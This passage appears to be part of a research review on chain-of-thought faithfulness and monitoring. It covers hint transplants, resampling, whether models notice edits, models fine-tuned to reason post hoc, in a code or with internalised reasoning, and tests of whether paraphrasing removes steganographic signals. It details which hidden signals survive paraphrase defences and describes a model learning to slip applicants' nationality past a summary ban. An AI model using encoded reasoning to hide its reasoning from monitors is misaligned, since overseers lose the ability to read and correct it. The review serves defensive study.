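The model answered each question 100 times with the hint and 100 times without it. The researchers selected 40 questions where the hint made the wrong answer at least 10 percentage points more likely. For each question, they picked one trace in which the model gave the hinted answer but did not mention the hint.

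They then presented the question without the hint, pasted in the first sentence of that trace, and had the model continue from there 100 times. They repeated this with the first two sentences, the first three, and so on. The hint could therefore influence the continuations only through the transplanted text.

The model gave the hinted answer more often as Macar and colleagues transplanted more of the trace. The increase was usually gradual, with no single sentence responsible for it. When the model had the hint, it also wrote "Wait" 30% less often, which suggests that it rechecked its reasoning less. Macar and colleagues call this nudged reasoning, in which the hint slightly biases many choices, such as which fact to recall or whether to go back and check, and the model then follows the resulting argument.

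They prefer this account to the idea that the model settles on an answer first and invents reasons afterwards. The gradual increase fits their account well. But any argument for B, including one the model wrote without a hint, should make B more likely when transplanted, and the effect should grow as the argument nears its conclusion. A useful control would be to transplant traces in which the model chose B without a hint. If the curves matched those from hinted traces, the hint would have affected which argument the model wrote but left no other sign in the text.

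A close reader of one of these traces could notice that it discusses B generously and the alternatives briefly, but could not tell that a professor's opinion was the cause. A faithful paraphrase would probably preserve the bias toward B, so the experiment does not reveal a code.

Macar and colleagues found something similar when Qwen3-8B decided whether to interview job applicants. The résumés were identical except for the names, which suggested a Black woman, a Black man, a white woman or a white man. Such models almost never mention ethnicity or gender in their reasoning.

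The researchers generated 500 traces for each version of a résumé and resampled once from every sentence, rather than resampling a few traces many times. They then grouped similar sentences to estimate how much each type changed the chance of an interview. In a separate regression, which sentences appeared accounted for an average of 77.5% of the difference between Black women and white men, and the result was statistically significant for five of the eight résumés. Most of the bias therefore seems to have passed through visible statements about the candidates, though a regression can't establish this as firmly as an intervention.

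Sentences saying that the question was only whether to interview the candidate raised the chance of an interview for all eight résumés, by up to 7.5 points. But "The candidate is John Smith", which doesn't evaluate the candidate, had effects from −2.6 to +1.5 points across five résumés. Because the sign varied, noise is a more likely explanation than a hidden dependency, so other effects of two or three points in this experiment also call for caution.

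### What resampling can detect in the wording

Neither *Thought Anchors* nor Macar and colleagues looked for codes in the wording. The definitions of their counterfactual measures imply that they would be poor at finding one, because they test whether the meaning of a sentence matters. Suppose a model stores a yes by writing "large" and a no by writing "big". If resampling replaced one word with the other, both measures would discard the new sentence because it would count as similar in meaning.

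A test for codes in the wording would need the opposite selection, keeping replacements that say the same thing in different words:

$$D_{KL}\big[\,p(A' \mid T_i \approx S_i,\; T_i \ne S_i)\;\|\;p(A)\,\big]$$

About half the replacements in *Thought Anchors* count as similar under its threshold of 0.8, so much of the data for such a test may already exist. But that threshold is too loose, and a tester would need a stricter check of meaning. Two sentences that differ only in one digit may well pass as similar, although the digit could change the answer. The existing measures could also understate the importance of calculations for the same reason, if the filter discards replacements with a different number.

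Such a test would also have low power for a single sentence. With 50 suitable replacements, 100 continuations from the original and answers split evenly, the standard error of the difference is about 8.7 percentage points. The test would need a difference of about 24 points to detect it 80% of the time. Pooling many sentences would help if the model used its code throughout.

More fundamentally, a model resampling its own text may write the same code again. The question and the earlier reasoning have not changed, so the model is probably still encoding "yes" and will choose "large" nearly every time. The code is then as overdetermined as the result of 6 × 4. The answer stays the same in all 100 continuations, even if the model relies completely on that word. Filtering by meaning does not solve this, because there may be almost no replacements that use the other word.

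A tester can force the other word into the text, but that makes the edit off-policy. This may not matter much for a single synonym, but a larger rewrite brings back the problem of unfamiliar text.

A compromise based on the transplant experiment would be to take reasoning that the model wrote under a hint, paraphrase it faithfully, and give both versions to the same model without the hint. The model could not then rebuild the code from the hint. If both versions shifted the answers equally, the meaning was probably responsible. If only the original did, the cause might be the wording or something the paraphraser left out.

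Another method in *Thought Anchors* leaves the text unchanged but stops later tokens from attending to a chosen sentence. This blocks both the sentence's meaning and its wording, so it should catch dependencies that the counterfactual measures discard. The two methods agreed only loosely on which sentences affected which others, with an average correlation of 0.20, or 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. The disagreement could have causes other than hidden codes, since blocking attention measures only direct effects and puts the model in a state that does not occur in normal use.

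### Whether models notice the edits

Foreign text can also distort a test if the model recognises it as foreign. In *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested four open models (GPT-OSS-120B, Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3-235B) on science questions, general exam questions and competition maths.

The experiments used six kinds of edit: inserting an irrelevant step, deleting a step, deleting the second half, paraphrasing a step, paraphrasing the whole text, and substituting another model's reasoning on the same problem. In the detection tests, a random half of the traces were altered, and the model was told that someone might have altered them.

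Even with this warning, accuracy was generally modestly above the 50% expected from guessing, and often not significantly. The models often failed to notice that half of their reasoning was missing. Without a warning, they performed at chance. They did no better when they had to look for changes while still reasoning. They were about as good at spotting changes in another model's reasoning as in their own. Napa and colleagues conclude that the models notice general oddities and have no special sense of their own style.

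Some of the null results are weak because the maths set had only 30 problems. A model would have had to score about 68% on it to do significantly better than guessing, compared with 57% on the 200 exam questions.

The models were also poor at locating changes. When told that someone had paraphrased or deleted one step, they found it in only a few percent of cases on the exam questions. They located an inserted step 42.5% to 89.5% of the time, depending on the model, but that step was a statement about the Amazon rainforest in the middle of unrelated reasoning.

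When the researchers inserted a step that was on topic but did not follow from the text, detection fell well below chance. This is odd because a model that never reported a change would still score 50% when half the traces are unaltered. The models may have failed to give a verdict in the required format or wrongly flagged many unaltered traces, so the result does not only measure how hard the inserted step was to detect.

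In some impressive exceptions, Kimi detected that a trace discussed options A to G and then I, omitting H, and it once identified a paraphrased step because all the other steps used the phrase "This means". The second case shows that a faithful paraphrase can be detectable from its style alone.

The results agree with earlier informal work by Cywiński and colleagues (2025), who tested DeepSeek's R1 and GPT-OSS-120B on maths problems. According to Napa and colleagues, the models rarely flagged edits, but were more likely to if an edit contradicted their instructions or affected a decision. Changing a decisive sentence may therefore be the kind of edit a model is most likely to notice.

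Napa and colleagues could not test closed frontier models, which they suspect would be the best at this, because the companies do not let outsiders write text into the hidden reasoning. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) partly worked around this restriction by putting text into the visible reply, in a block labelled as thinking, which may not be equivalent to editing the real hidden reasoning.

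The researchers asked models to choose between harmless options, such as indie games or blockbuster games, and kept the questions that a model answered consistently across seven wordings. They then inserted unfinished reasoning that leaned towards the option the model had not chosen, let the model continue, and asked it afterwards whether any of the text had come from someone else.

Claude Opus 4.5 recognised about 35% of the altered traces and never flagged an unaltered one, for a balanced accuracy (the average of its success rates on altered and unaltered text) of 67.6%. With the strongest prompting the researchers tried, it detected 95% of the alterations. Warning the model before it continued also produced more false alarms. Models rarely mentioned alterations when they were only asked to continue a conversation.

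Opus 4.5 returned to its own preference in 48.6% of cases, and in about half of those it did not identify the text as foreign. Asking a model whether it noticed an edit is therefore not a sufficient check. An edit may leave the outcome unchanged because the model returns to its usual answer, and a tester could wrongly conclude that this kind of reasoning has no influence.

Whether a model went back to its preference depended mainly on which option the inserted text favoured, while whether it recognised the text as foreign depended more on style. Anthropic's models were much more likely to notice the insertion when another model had rephrased the reasoning. Rephrasing had little consistent effect on whether the models resisted the text, which is reassuring for paraphrase tests for hidden codes because they make the same kind of change.

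In one experiment with longer transcripts, some apparent recognition came from hidden formatting tags that the testing software had added to messages from GPT-5.2. Opus 4.5 cited the tags as a sign that the messages were not its own, and its verdicts changed substantially when Wang and colleagues removed them. A tester can check for such accidents by passing an unaltered trace through the same software and seeing whether the model treats it differently from the original.

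## Three measures tested on models with planted faults, 2026

A tester can remove a chain of thought, reword it or replace it with irrelevant text, but the result of each change has more than one possible explanation. In *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models*, Liu, Williams-King and colleagues (2026) turned each change into a score and interpreted the three scores together. They deliberately trained models to reason badly so that they could check the scores against known answers.

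### Planting the faults

They chose three kinds of puzzle that a model can rarely solve without writing out its reasoning. In Binary Alternation, the model works out how many swaps would make a string of zeros and ones alternate. In Calendar Arithmetic, it counts the business days between two dates, or finds the date a given time before or after another. In Largest Island, it finds the size of the biggest connected group of ones in a grid. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, solved 15% to 18% of these puzzles without reasoning and 92.5% to 100% with it.

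Liu and colleagues planted the faults in a different model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, an open reasoning model with 7 billion parameters. For each fault, they fine-tuned the model on 5,000 examples per task. Each example had a question, a chain of thought and a correct answer. They also trained a healthy version for comparison.

| Version | What the prompt adds | Reasoning in the training examples |
|---|---|---|
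| Healthy | A request to think step by step | Correct reasoning |
| Post-hoc | The correct answer, with a request to justify it | The same correct reasoning |
| Encoded | A codebook and an example of its use | Correct reasoning put into the code |
| Internalised | An instruction to write about another task | Reasoning about another task |

The post-hoc model starts with its answer. The encoded model writes in a private code, which for Largest Island replaces 0 with "plankton", 1 with "minnow" and a row with a "latitude-band". The model with internalised reasoning works out the answer in its internal states while writing about something else, much as other models have computed over filler tokens.

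A person reading the published examples would notice all three faults. The post-hoc model opens with the correct answer, the internalised model produces text about a binary string when the question is about a grid, and the encoded model produces text about fish.

### The scores and their expected pattern

The model first reasons about a question in its usual way and gives an answer, right or wrong. Write p for the probability it assigns to that answer after its own reasoning. The tester then measures the probability of the same answer under three other conditions:

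- p_N, when the prompt tells the model not to reason
- p_P, after GPT-4o-mini has paraphrased the reasoning at about the same length
- p_S, when reasoning about an irrelevant task, with the same number of tokens, replaces the original

The scores are

$$\text{Necessity} = \frac{\log p - \log p_N}{-(\log p + \log p_N)}$$

$$\text{Paraphrasability} = \frac{\log p_P - \log p}{-(\log p_P + \log p)}$$

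$$\text{Substantivity} = \frac{\log p - \log p_S}{-(\log p + \log p_S)}$$

All three measures lie between −1 and 1, and higher values are healthier. Necessity is near 1 if the answer becomes very unlikely without the reasoning and near 0 if removing the reasoning makes no difference. Substantivity uses the same scale but tests the content of the reasoning, by replacing it with text of the same length. Paraphrasability reverses the order of the terms, so it is 0 if rewording the reasoning makes no difference and negative if rewording makes the answer less likely.

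| Reasoning | Necessity | Paraphrasability | Substantivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | Positive | Near 0 | Positive |
| Encoded | Positive | Negative | Positive |
| Internalised | Positive | Near 0 | Near 0 |
| Post-hoc | Near 0 | No prediction | No prediction |

Only paraphrasability distinguishes encoded reasoning from healthy reasoning, so a tester who measured only necessity and substantivity would pass an encoded model as healthy. Only substantivity distinguishes internalised reasoning from healthy reasoning. If necessity is near 0, the other two scores add little to the diagnosis.

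### When the model is nearly certain

The formulas compare logarithms of probabilities, which can make a small change look large. Suppose that a paraphrase lowers the probability of the answer from 0.90 to 0.30. With natural logarithms, paraphrasability is

$$\frac{-1.204 + 0.105}{1.204 + 0.105} \approx -0.84$$

That seems reasonable for a change that would usually cost the model its answer. But if the probability falls only from 0.99 to 0.97, the score is

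$$\frac{-0.0305 + 0.0101}{0.0305 + 0.0101} \approx -0.50$$

The model would still give the same answer 97 times in 100. A fall from 0.50 to 0.125 also scores −0.50, but a fall from 0.40 to 0.10 scores only −0.43.

This happens because the score depends only on the ratio of the two logarithms. Going from 0.99 to 0.97 roughly triples the logarithm, and so does going from 0.50 to 0.125. Reasoning models are often nearly certain of an answer once they have finished reasoning, so the first case is probably the usual one. Reporting the raw probabilities next to the score would show whether a bad value reflects a real loss.

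The published results suggest that this matters in practice. A healthy model should have a paraphrasability near 0, but on Largest Island the plotted averages for all the versions, including the healthy one, are roughly −0.15 or lower. A drop in probability from 0.99 to about 0.986 is enough to produce −0.15. A fixed threshold slightly below zero would therefore have flagged the healthy model as faulty.

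### Which score found which fault

Liu and colleagues avoided fixed thresholds by comparing each version with the model before training. They used Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores:

$$d = \frac{\text{healthy average} - \text{faulty average}}{\text{standard deviation}}$$

The researchers calculated the three measures at four checkpoints during training. As predicted, necessity identified the post-hoc model, paraphrasability identified the encoded model, and substantivity identified the internalised model.

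The plotted values of d go up to about 1.5. If the scores follow a bell curve, a d of 1 means that a randomly chosen score from a healthy model beats a randomly chosen score from a faulty one 76% of the time. That is enough to tell two models apart over a hundred questions, but not to judge a single chain of thought. Liu and colleagues suggest that the scores take little enough compute to run while a model is in use, but this would work only if someone pooled them over many questions.

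The paraphrasability signal was clearest at early checkpoints and then faded, most visibly on Largest Island. A tester who looked only at the finished model could have missed most of it. The encoded model's substantivity should have matched the healthy model's, but at the last checkpoint it was still slightly higher on Largest Island and lower on Calendar Arithmetic.

Liu and colleagues attribute some of these deviations to the difficulty of planting the faults without making the model worse at the task. Accuracy at the last checkpoint was as follows.

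| Task | Healthy | Encoded | Internalised | Post-hoc |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary Alternation | 97% | 94% | 98% | 99% |
| Calendar Arithmetic | 91% | 87% | 11% | 98% |
| Largest Island | 99% | 61% | 48% | 100% |

The internalised model's accuracy on Calendar Arithmetic fell from 93% at step 14 of training to 16% at step 30. Presumably it was still reasoning about the dates at step 14 and started writing irrelevant text between those steps. By step 30 it did no better than Qwen3-4B had done without reasoning, so it was hardly working out the answer internally. Its substantivity could still be near 0, because no irrelevant text would help it more than another. A low substantivity score shows that a model doesn't use the content of its reasoning, but it suggests that the model is doing the work elsewhere only if accuracy is also high. Of these tasks, only Binary Alternation clearly meets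 that condition.

As the encoded model's paraphrasability signal faded during training, its accuracy on Largest Island also fell, from 96% to 61%. The formula may link the two declines. If the model also became less sure of its answers, the same proportional drop after a paraphrase would give a weaker signal. For example, a threefold drop from 0.90 to 0.30 gives −0.84, while one from 0.60 to 0.20 gives −0.52.

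Alternatively, the model may have stopped relying on the code. In the example from the last checkpoint, the grid contains two adjacent ones, which should both be minnows. The model wrote "a salmon and a tuna", the code words for 2 and 3, and still gave the correct answer, 2. If that happened often, a paraphrase had little code left to break. One example can't settle whether the model still relied on the code, but deliberately inserting wrong code words and checking whether the answer changes would.

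Liu and colleagues also tried a second paraphraser, Gemini 2.0 Flash. The encoded model's average score was −0.037 with Gemini and −0.048 with GPT-4o-mini, each with a standard deviation of about 0.06, so the choice between these two paraphrasers made little difference. But because both averages are so close to zero, a reader could not detect a code from them without a healthy model's scores for comparison.

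### What else changes between conditions

These tests often change the prompt as well as the reasoning text. To measure whether the post-hoc model needed its reasoning, Liu and colleagues told it the correct answer and asked it not to reason. Any model that can copy a number would do well with that prompt, including the healthy one. The near-zero necessity score is correct, but it reflects the prompt as much as the model's fault.

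Substantivity has a less obvious version of the problem. The internalised model's usual prompt already tells it to write about another task, so the test only swaps one irrelevant text for another under the same instruction. For the healthy model, the test changes both the prompt, from ordinary to strange, and the reasoning, from good to irrelevant. Some of the gap between the two models may therefore come from the change of prompt. A cleaner test would also give the healthy model the strange prompt with its own reasoning left in place.

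Liu and colleagues warn that removing or replacing reasoning gives some models less familiar input than others. A model trained heavily on one reasoning format therefore scores higher on necessity and substantivity, and looks healthier than it is. On paraphrasability, a model confused by unfamiliar wording looks less healthy than it is, because paraphrasing seems to have removed a code it relied on. *What can Wittgenstein teach us about LLM safety research*, a post by a member of the team, also cautions against using paraphrasability alone, because some legitimate reasoning is hard to reword.

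They also had to assume that the original OLMo was healthy, since no independent check exists. If it already ignored some of its reasoning, a later version that did the same would look normal. The comparison can detect a change during training, but a company checking its current model has no certified healthy copy to compare it with.

### From planted faults to unplanned ones

When a fault is planted, the tester knows it is there and can tell when a measure misses it. If a score failed to detect a codebook of fish names, nobody should trust it to detect a subtler code. But detecting fish names is little evidence that a score would detect a code in word order or in the choice between two synonyms. An unplanned code would also lack a prompt that explains it.

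A model that reasons post hoc without being designed to would have to reach its answer on its own, and this does seem to happen. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) reports that on some tasks a simple classifier, or probe, can read the final answer from a model's internal state before the reasoning begins. Pushing the state in the direction found by the probe changed the answer far more than equally large pushes in unrelated directions.

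A model asked to justify a given answer may not resemble one that does so unprompted. Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026), in *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, had seven open models either solve maths problems or justify an answer they were given, a task much like the planted post-hoc fault. Probes could tell the two kinds of reasoning apart in every model. In two of the models, they then tried the same probes on reasoning that human annotators had labelled faithful or unfaithful, and found no significant transfer.

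A less direct way of planting faults did somewhat better. Angdembay and colleagues took problems that a model had got wrong, hinted at the right answer, and kept the cases where the model switched to it without mentioning the hint. For Llama 3.1, probes trained on these cases scored 0.62 on average at picking out annotated unfaithful reasoning among wrong answers, where 0.5 is guessing. For Qwen2.5, probes trained on cases from the same maths problems did not transfer. These tests measure internal states, so they don't show that necessity would fail on natural cases, but they do suggest that the tidiest way to plant a fault can produce one rather different from a natural fault.

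The same study gives a reason to be careful with removal tests. One common measure deletes reasoning steps one at a time and treats a large effect on the answer as a sign of faithfulness. It scored 0.35 against the human labels, meaning that larger effects tended to go with unfaithful reasoning. Angdembay and colleagues suggest that a model that has solved a problem can work out the answer again when a step is missing, whereas a justification built around one answer fails without that step. Necessity removes all the reasoning at once, which makes recovery harder, but a low score on easy problems could still mean that the model can solve them without the reasoning.

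The way researchers plant a fault also affects what a test finds. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, examined 80 released models trained to follow a hidden rule when making decisions, such as whether to buy a car. The models' reasoning averaged 46.7% on a scale where 100% means a judge can't tell it from the original model's. Retraining the models on pairs of preferred and rejected answers made their reasoning more natural. Where retraining also restored more of their general ability, one method for reading internal states tended to recover the hidden rule better. Liu and colleagues used ordinary fine-tuning on narrow tasks, which can badly damage a model, as the 11% on Calendar Arithmetic shows.

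Wang and colleagues also blend a trained model's weights with the original's, which weakens the planted behaviour and the damage together. Doing the same with the encoded model could produce a series of progressively weaker codes, and a tester could find where paraphrasability stops detecting them.

Testers can also plant a fact instead of a style of reasoning. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) edits two copies of a model so that one treats Berlin as the capital of France and the other London. Both copies answer no to the same question for different reasons, and the tester knows which explanation belongs to which copy. Neither copy has to write oddly, but the method provides no evidence about codes.

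A model with none of the three planted faults can still leave out of its reasoning something that influenced its answer. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026) studied hard medical diagnoses that a model had less than a 1% chance of giving without reasoning. By comparing how often the model reached the diagnosis with and without a given detail in the prompt, the researchers calculated that the patient's sex had influenced at least 19% of these correct answers. The model almost never mentioned this influence in its reasoning. They note that a model may need the text for one part of a problem, such as converting laboratory values, while another detail affects the answer separately. If the rest of the reasoning is sound and plainly worded, the model would show the healthy pattern on all three scores.

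## How often paraphrasing misses a planted signal or damages the meaning, 2026

In his retraining test, Roger had to guess how much of a hidden code his paraphrases would have removed. Anwar and colleagues planted known signals in ordinary text, so they could measure how much of each signal survived a rewrite and how often the rewrite damaged the text.

### Six signals in loan summaries

The task is adapted from *MONA* (2025), by Farquhar, Varma and colleagues. A model reads a loan application and writes a summary. In a separate run, the model sees only the summary and accepts or rejects the application. The answer key accepts every English applicant and rejects every Welsh one, and the applicants' finances point to the right decision only about 70% of the time. The summary must not mention nationality, so if the model scores well above 70% in the second run, it must be getting the applicant's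 nationality from some other feature of the summary.

In the original task, the model discovered its own signal through reinforcement learning. Anwar and colleagues instead chose the signals and trained Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model with 30 billion parameters, on summaries that already contained them. The training prompts did not describe the signals, so the model had to learn them from examples.

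Of the six signals, two were in the format, such as the style of the headings, and two were in the wording, such as the choice between two near-synonyms. The last two were in the meaning. One depended on which concerns the summary raised, and the other on whether it presented the applicant's education and job as strengths or weaknesses. With the original summaries, the trained reader made the right decision 100% of the time for all six signals.

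### What the paraphrasers removed

An untrained copy of the same model paraphrased the summaries, using one of two prompts. The mild prompt, adapted from Roger's, contained instructions to keep every detail and the order of the steps. The aggressive prompt included a warning that the text might contain hidden information and an instruction to change everything except the meaning. For each signal, Anwar and colleagues paraphrased 1,000 new summaries and averaged the results over three training runs. The table shows how often the trained reader still made the right decision; guessing would be right 50% of the time.

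| Place | Signal | After mild paraphrase | After aggressive paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format | Headings | 100% | 61% |
| Format | Lists | 96% | 74% |
| Wording | Word choice | 84% | 38% |
| Wording | Sentence form | 50% | 52% |
| Meaning | Concerns raised | 100% | 95% |
| Meaning | Slant on the facts | 100% | 100% |

The mild paraphraser left five of the six signals largely readable. It was prompted to give all lists the same format but often didn't. In one published example it changed the list style, and in another it kept the original.

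These figures give an estimate of r, the share of cases in which a signal survives. If the reader guesses whenever the signal is missing, its accuracy A is

$$A = r + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-r), \qquad \text{so} \qquad r = 2A - 1$$

For lists under the mild paraphrase, r is 0.92, whereas Roger had assumed at most 0.8. With the higher value, his drop of about 1.4 points would be consistent with a code worth up to 17.5 points instead of 7. If r were 1, as it is for headings, there would be no upper limit. Roger used a different paraphraser on mathematical text, so these values do not transfer directly to his experiment, but they suggest that his assumption could have been too optimistic.

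The 38% accuracy for word choice is about eight standard errors below guessing, so the paraphrased text must still have contained information about the right answer, which the reader interpreted the wrong way round. The paraphraser may have tended to replace one of the two words with the other, the kind of consistent swap that Roger worried about. A drop in the original reader's accuracy therefore doesn't prove that the signal is gone.

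A tester can detect a signal without removing all of it. With 1,000 summaries, the mild paraphrase would clearly reveal both wording signals, and the aggressive one would also reveal both format signals. The 4-point drop for lists under the mild paraphrase and the 5-point drop for concerns under the aggressive one are larger than chance would explain, but a tester who did not know about the signals could attribute them to lost content. Neither paraphrase provided any evidence of the slant.

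### What the paraphrasers damaged

To check whether paraphrasing preserved the meaning, Anwar and colleagues had the same base model compare 100 summaries with their paraphrases for each signal and each prompt. It classified 3% of the mild paraphrases and 16% of the aggressive ones as damaged. For the aggressive prompt, the rate ranged from 12% to 24% depending on the signal.

Some of the errors were serious. One paraphrase turned annual expenses of $18,742 into monthly expenses, a twelvefold change. Another turned 12 years in a job into "a decade and a half", and others dropped the dollar amounts.

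But the judge was also sometimes too strict. It marked one paraphrase as damaged even though the income, expenses, loan amount and job were the same as in the original, with only the numbers written out in words. The 16% may therefore overstate the damage somewhat, and a comparison with human judgments would have been useful.

In a second check, which did not rely on a judge's opinion, Anwar and colleagues paraphrased 2,000 summaries that had never contained a signal. They gave the paraphrases to a reader that had learned to make decisions from ordinary summaries. Apart from chance, any change in the reader's accuracy had to come from content that the paraphrasing lost or altered.

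| Summaries without a signal | All applications | Should be accepted | Should be rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 69% | 71% | 67% |
| Mild paraphrase | 67% | 69% | 66% |
| Aggressive paraphrase | 66% | 74% | 59% |

The overall drop of 3 points after aggressive paraphrasing combines a gain on applications that should be accepted with a loss on those that should be rejected. The reader accepted more of both, probably because vague wording hid the high expenses that should have led to a rejection.

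Anwar and colleagues base their criticism of the retraining test on these results, but their control weakens part of the argument. The aggressive paraphrase lowered scores by 3 points on summaries without a signal, but by 26 to 62 points on those with a signal in the format or wording. A tester who knew which texts had no signal could reasonably attribute most of the larger drop to the signal. Anwar and colleagues also measured only the paraphrasing step, without retraining a model on the results, so their conclusion about the whole procedure is plausible but untested.

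The amount of rewording poorly predicted whether a signal would disappear. Under the aggressive prompt, 83% of the two-word sequences in the slanted summaries were new, but the slant remained fully readable. Under the mild prompt, only 42% were new in the summaries with a signal in their sentence form, yet that signal disappeared completely.

### Why signals in the meaning survive

The last two signals survive for the same reason as a code in the choice of numbers for checking a formula. If a signal b depends only on the meaning m(z) of a text z, so that b = f(m(z)), a faithful paraphrase T leaves it unchanged:

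$$f(m(T(z))) = f(m(z)) = b$$

These signals are a borderline case of a hidden dependency, because the words mean what they appear to mean. Someone reading one summary would see an ordinary opinion about an applicant's education. To notice the pattern, a reader would have to compare many summaries and know each applicant's nationality.

Such a signal is easier to find by changing the input than by changing the output. *MONA* changed only the nationality in an application and found subtle changes in the summary, which the model had learned to use to reject the applicant. The tester must already suspect that nationality matters, but doesn't need to know how the summary conveys it.

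Zhou and May (2026), in *Conceptual Steganography*, found that signals hidden in high-level reasoning patterns survived ordinary paraphrasing better than signals hidden in keywords. However, paraphrasing that targeted the specific pattern removed much of the signal.

### Comparing two readers

Anwar and colleagues propose leaving the text unchanged and comparing how much it helps two models. The receiver may have the code, while the sentinel is a trusted model of similar ability without it. If the text helps the receiver more, it may contain something that only the receiver can use.

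They measure this help as usable information. Let Z be the text, Y the right answer and X anything else that the reader sees. For a class of readers V, let U be the best average score that any reader in the class can achieve. The usable information in Z is then

$$I_V(Z \to Y) = U_V(X, Z) - U_V(X)$$

Usable information is the improvement in the score from having the text. In Claude Shannon's classical theory, an encrypted document contains as much information as the original, but its usable information is zero for a reader that can't decrypt it.

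The steganographic gap is the difference between the two readers' improvements:

$$\Delta = I_{\text{receiver}} - I_{\text{sentinel}}$$

For the loan task, Anwar and colleagues trained the sentinel on 1,500 ordinary summaries. On others of the same kind it scored 68%, close to the 70% that the finances allow. On the summaries with a signal in their lists, the receiver scored 100% and the sentinel 66%. If both would score 50% by guessing without a summary, then

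$$\Delta = (100 - 50) - (66 - 50) = 50 - 16 = 34 \text{ points}$$

When the starting scores are equal, they cancel, so the gap is the difference in accuracy. Dividing the gap by the receiver's improvement gives the normalised gap, here 34/50, or 0.68. This means the sentinel could not use about two thirds of what the receiver gained from the summary.

| Signal | Sentinel's accuracy | Gap, original text | Gap, mild paraphrase | Gap, aggressive paraphrase |
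|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headings | 48% | 52 points | 51 | 13 |
| Lists | 66% | 34 points | 29 | 8 |
| Word choice | 73% | 28 points | 12 | −32 |
| Sentence form | 74% | 27 points | −23 | −21 |
| Concerns raised | 52% | 48 points | 47 | 42 |
| Slant on the facts | 72% | 28 points | 29 | 30 |

On the original text, the gap was positive for all six signals, from 27 to 52 points, including the two that paraphrasing had missed.

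Anwar and colleagues also suggest using the gap to check whether a paraphraser has removed a signal. A large remaining gap is good evidence that the signal survived, but a gap near zero is harder to interpret. The receiver had learned to rely so heavily on the signal that it seems not to have used the finances. When the paraphrase removed the sentence-form signal, the receiver scored 50% while the sentinel scored over 70% from the same text, which is why some gaps are negative.

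Such a receiver would match a sentinel at 67% if the signal survived in about a third of the summaries, since 0.34 + 0.66/2 = 0.67. The gap would then be zero even though a third of the signal remained. Usable information is defined by the best score the receiver could achieve, including by using the finances. Retraining the receiver on paraphrased summaries would give a better estimate of that score.

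Anwar and colleagues also used the gap to train a paraphraser. In a coin-flip tracking task, a model had learned to write code words for heads and tails. They rewarded the paraphraser for closing the gap without changing the receiver's answers. The sentinel's improvement from the text rose from about 4 points to 48, while the receiver's stayed at 51. The trained paraphraser had replaced the code words with plain ones, making the hidden information readable rather than removing it. A paraphraser trained only to preserve the answers left almost all of the gap. The method requires a receiver that already uses the code and doesn't provide a way to find one.

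### When the gap comes from the sentinel

The largest gap, 52 points for headings, was partly a false alarm. The summaries with this signal were long and analytical, while the sentinel had trained on short lists. The unfamiliar style led it to accept nearly everyone, regardless of their finances. When Anwar and colleagues asked the sentinel to rewrite each summary in its own style before deciding, its accuracy rose from 48% to 65%, which reduced the gap to about 35 points.

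Unfamiliar style alone accounted for about 17 points. Summaries with no signal might produce a gap of that size if the receiver was used to their style and the sentinel was not. The loan experiment had no receiver trained without a signal, so it shows that the gap can detect these six signals but not how often it would raise a false alarm.

The gap for the concerns signal stayed at about 50 points after rewriting. Anwar and colleagues consider this gap genuine because the summaries with this signal contain invented concerns, such as a missing credit history, which the receiver ignores but the sentinel does not.

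This explanation is doubtful because the invented concerns appear only in the summaries of Welsh applicants, whom the answer key rejects. A sentinel that treated these concerns as real should have correctly rejected more of these applicants. It may instead have made errors because the summaries were in another unfamiliar style. Counting its wrong acceptances and wrong rejections separately would help to settle this.

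A sentinel can also differ from the receiver in ability. In another experiment, Anwar and colleagues gave readable reasoning about school maths problems to a receiver with 14 billion parameters and a sentinel with 3 billion. The receiver's accuracy rose from 32% without the reasoning to 91% with it, and the sentinel's rose from 15% to 93%. The gap was

$$\Delta = (91 - 32) - (93 - 15) = 59 - 78 = -19 \text{ points}$$

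The weaker model gained more because it had more room to improve. If some of the reasoning had been encoded, this difference could have cancelled out a real gap. In a test that encoded increasing shares of the words with a simple cipher, the gap with this weaker sentinel became positive only once almost a third of the words were encoded. With a sentinel the same size as the receiver, it became positive at about a tenth.

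If the sentinel is too weak to use the text, the gap will be too large. Anwar and colleagues therefore recommend comparing several sentinels of different ability. A gap that persists with strong sentinels is better evidence of a hidden code.

Even a strong model can be a poor sentinel if it does not attempt the task. Anwar and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to reason in a cipher while planting a secret flaw in a program, then tested which models could recover the secret from the reasoning. With GPT-5 as the sentinel, the normalised gap reached its maximum of 1, but GPT-5 had often returned an empty response. The gaps were much smaller with another copy of GPT-4.1 as the sentinel, because it could read much of the cipher. It is hard to find a suitable sentinel for a leading model, because one from the same family as the receiver may be able to read part of the code, while one from another family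 may differ in too many other ways.

### A signal that anyone can read

In another version of the loan task, Anwar and colleagues rewarded a smaller model for describing applicants positively if they should be accepted and negatively if not, without mentioning nationality. The model's decisions became about 90% accurate. The sentinel was the same model before this training. Both readers also saw the application with the nationality removed.

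With the summary, the receiver and the sentinel both made the right loan decision 88% of the time. The summary improved the receiver's accuracy by 11 points and the sentinel's by twice as much, so the normalised gap was −1. The receiver must have started at about 77% and the sentinel at about 66%. The gap is negative because the sentinel started lower, and the equal final scores show more directly that the receiver had no private advantage.

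This is the right result for a test of hidden codes, since any capable reader can tell whether a summary is favourable. The test doesn't measure whether the decisions are fair, so an auditor would need a different one to detect discrimination. The summary still conveyed a decision based on nationality, and neither model could identify the applicant's nationality from it.

A signal may also start public and become private. Anwar and colleagues note that the model in *MONA* first used tone as a public signal, then, after much more reinforcement learning, moved to a signal that an untrained model could not read. Their own training did not run that long because it became unstable. A test partway through training could therefore correctly find no gap and still be weak evidence about the final model.

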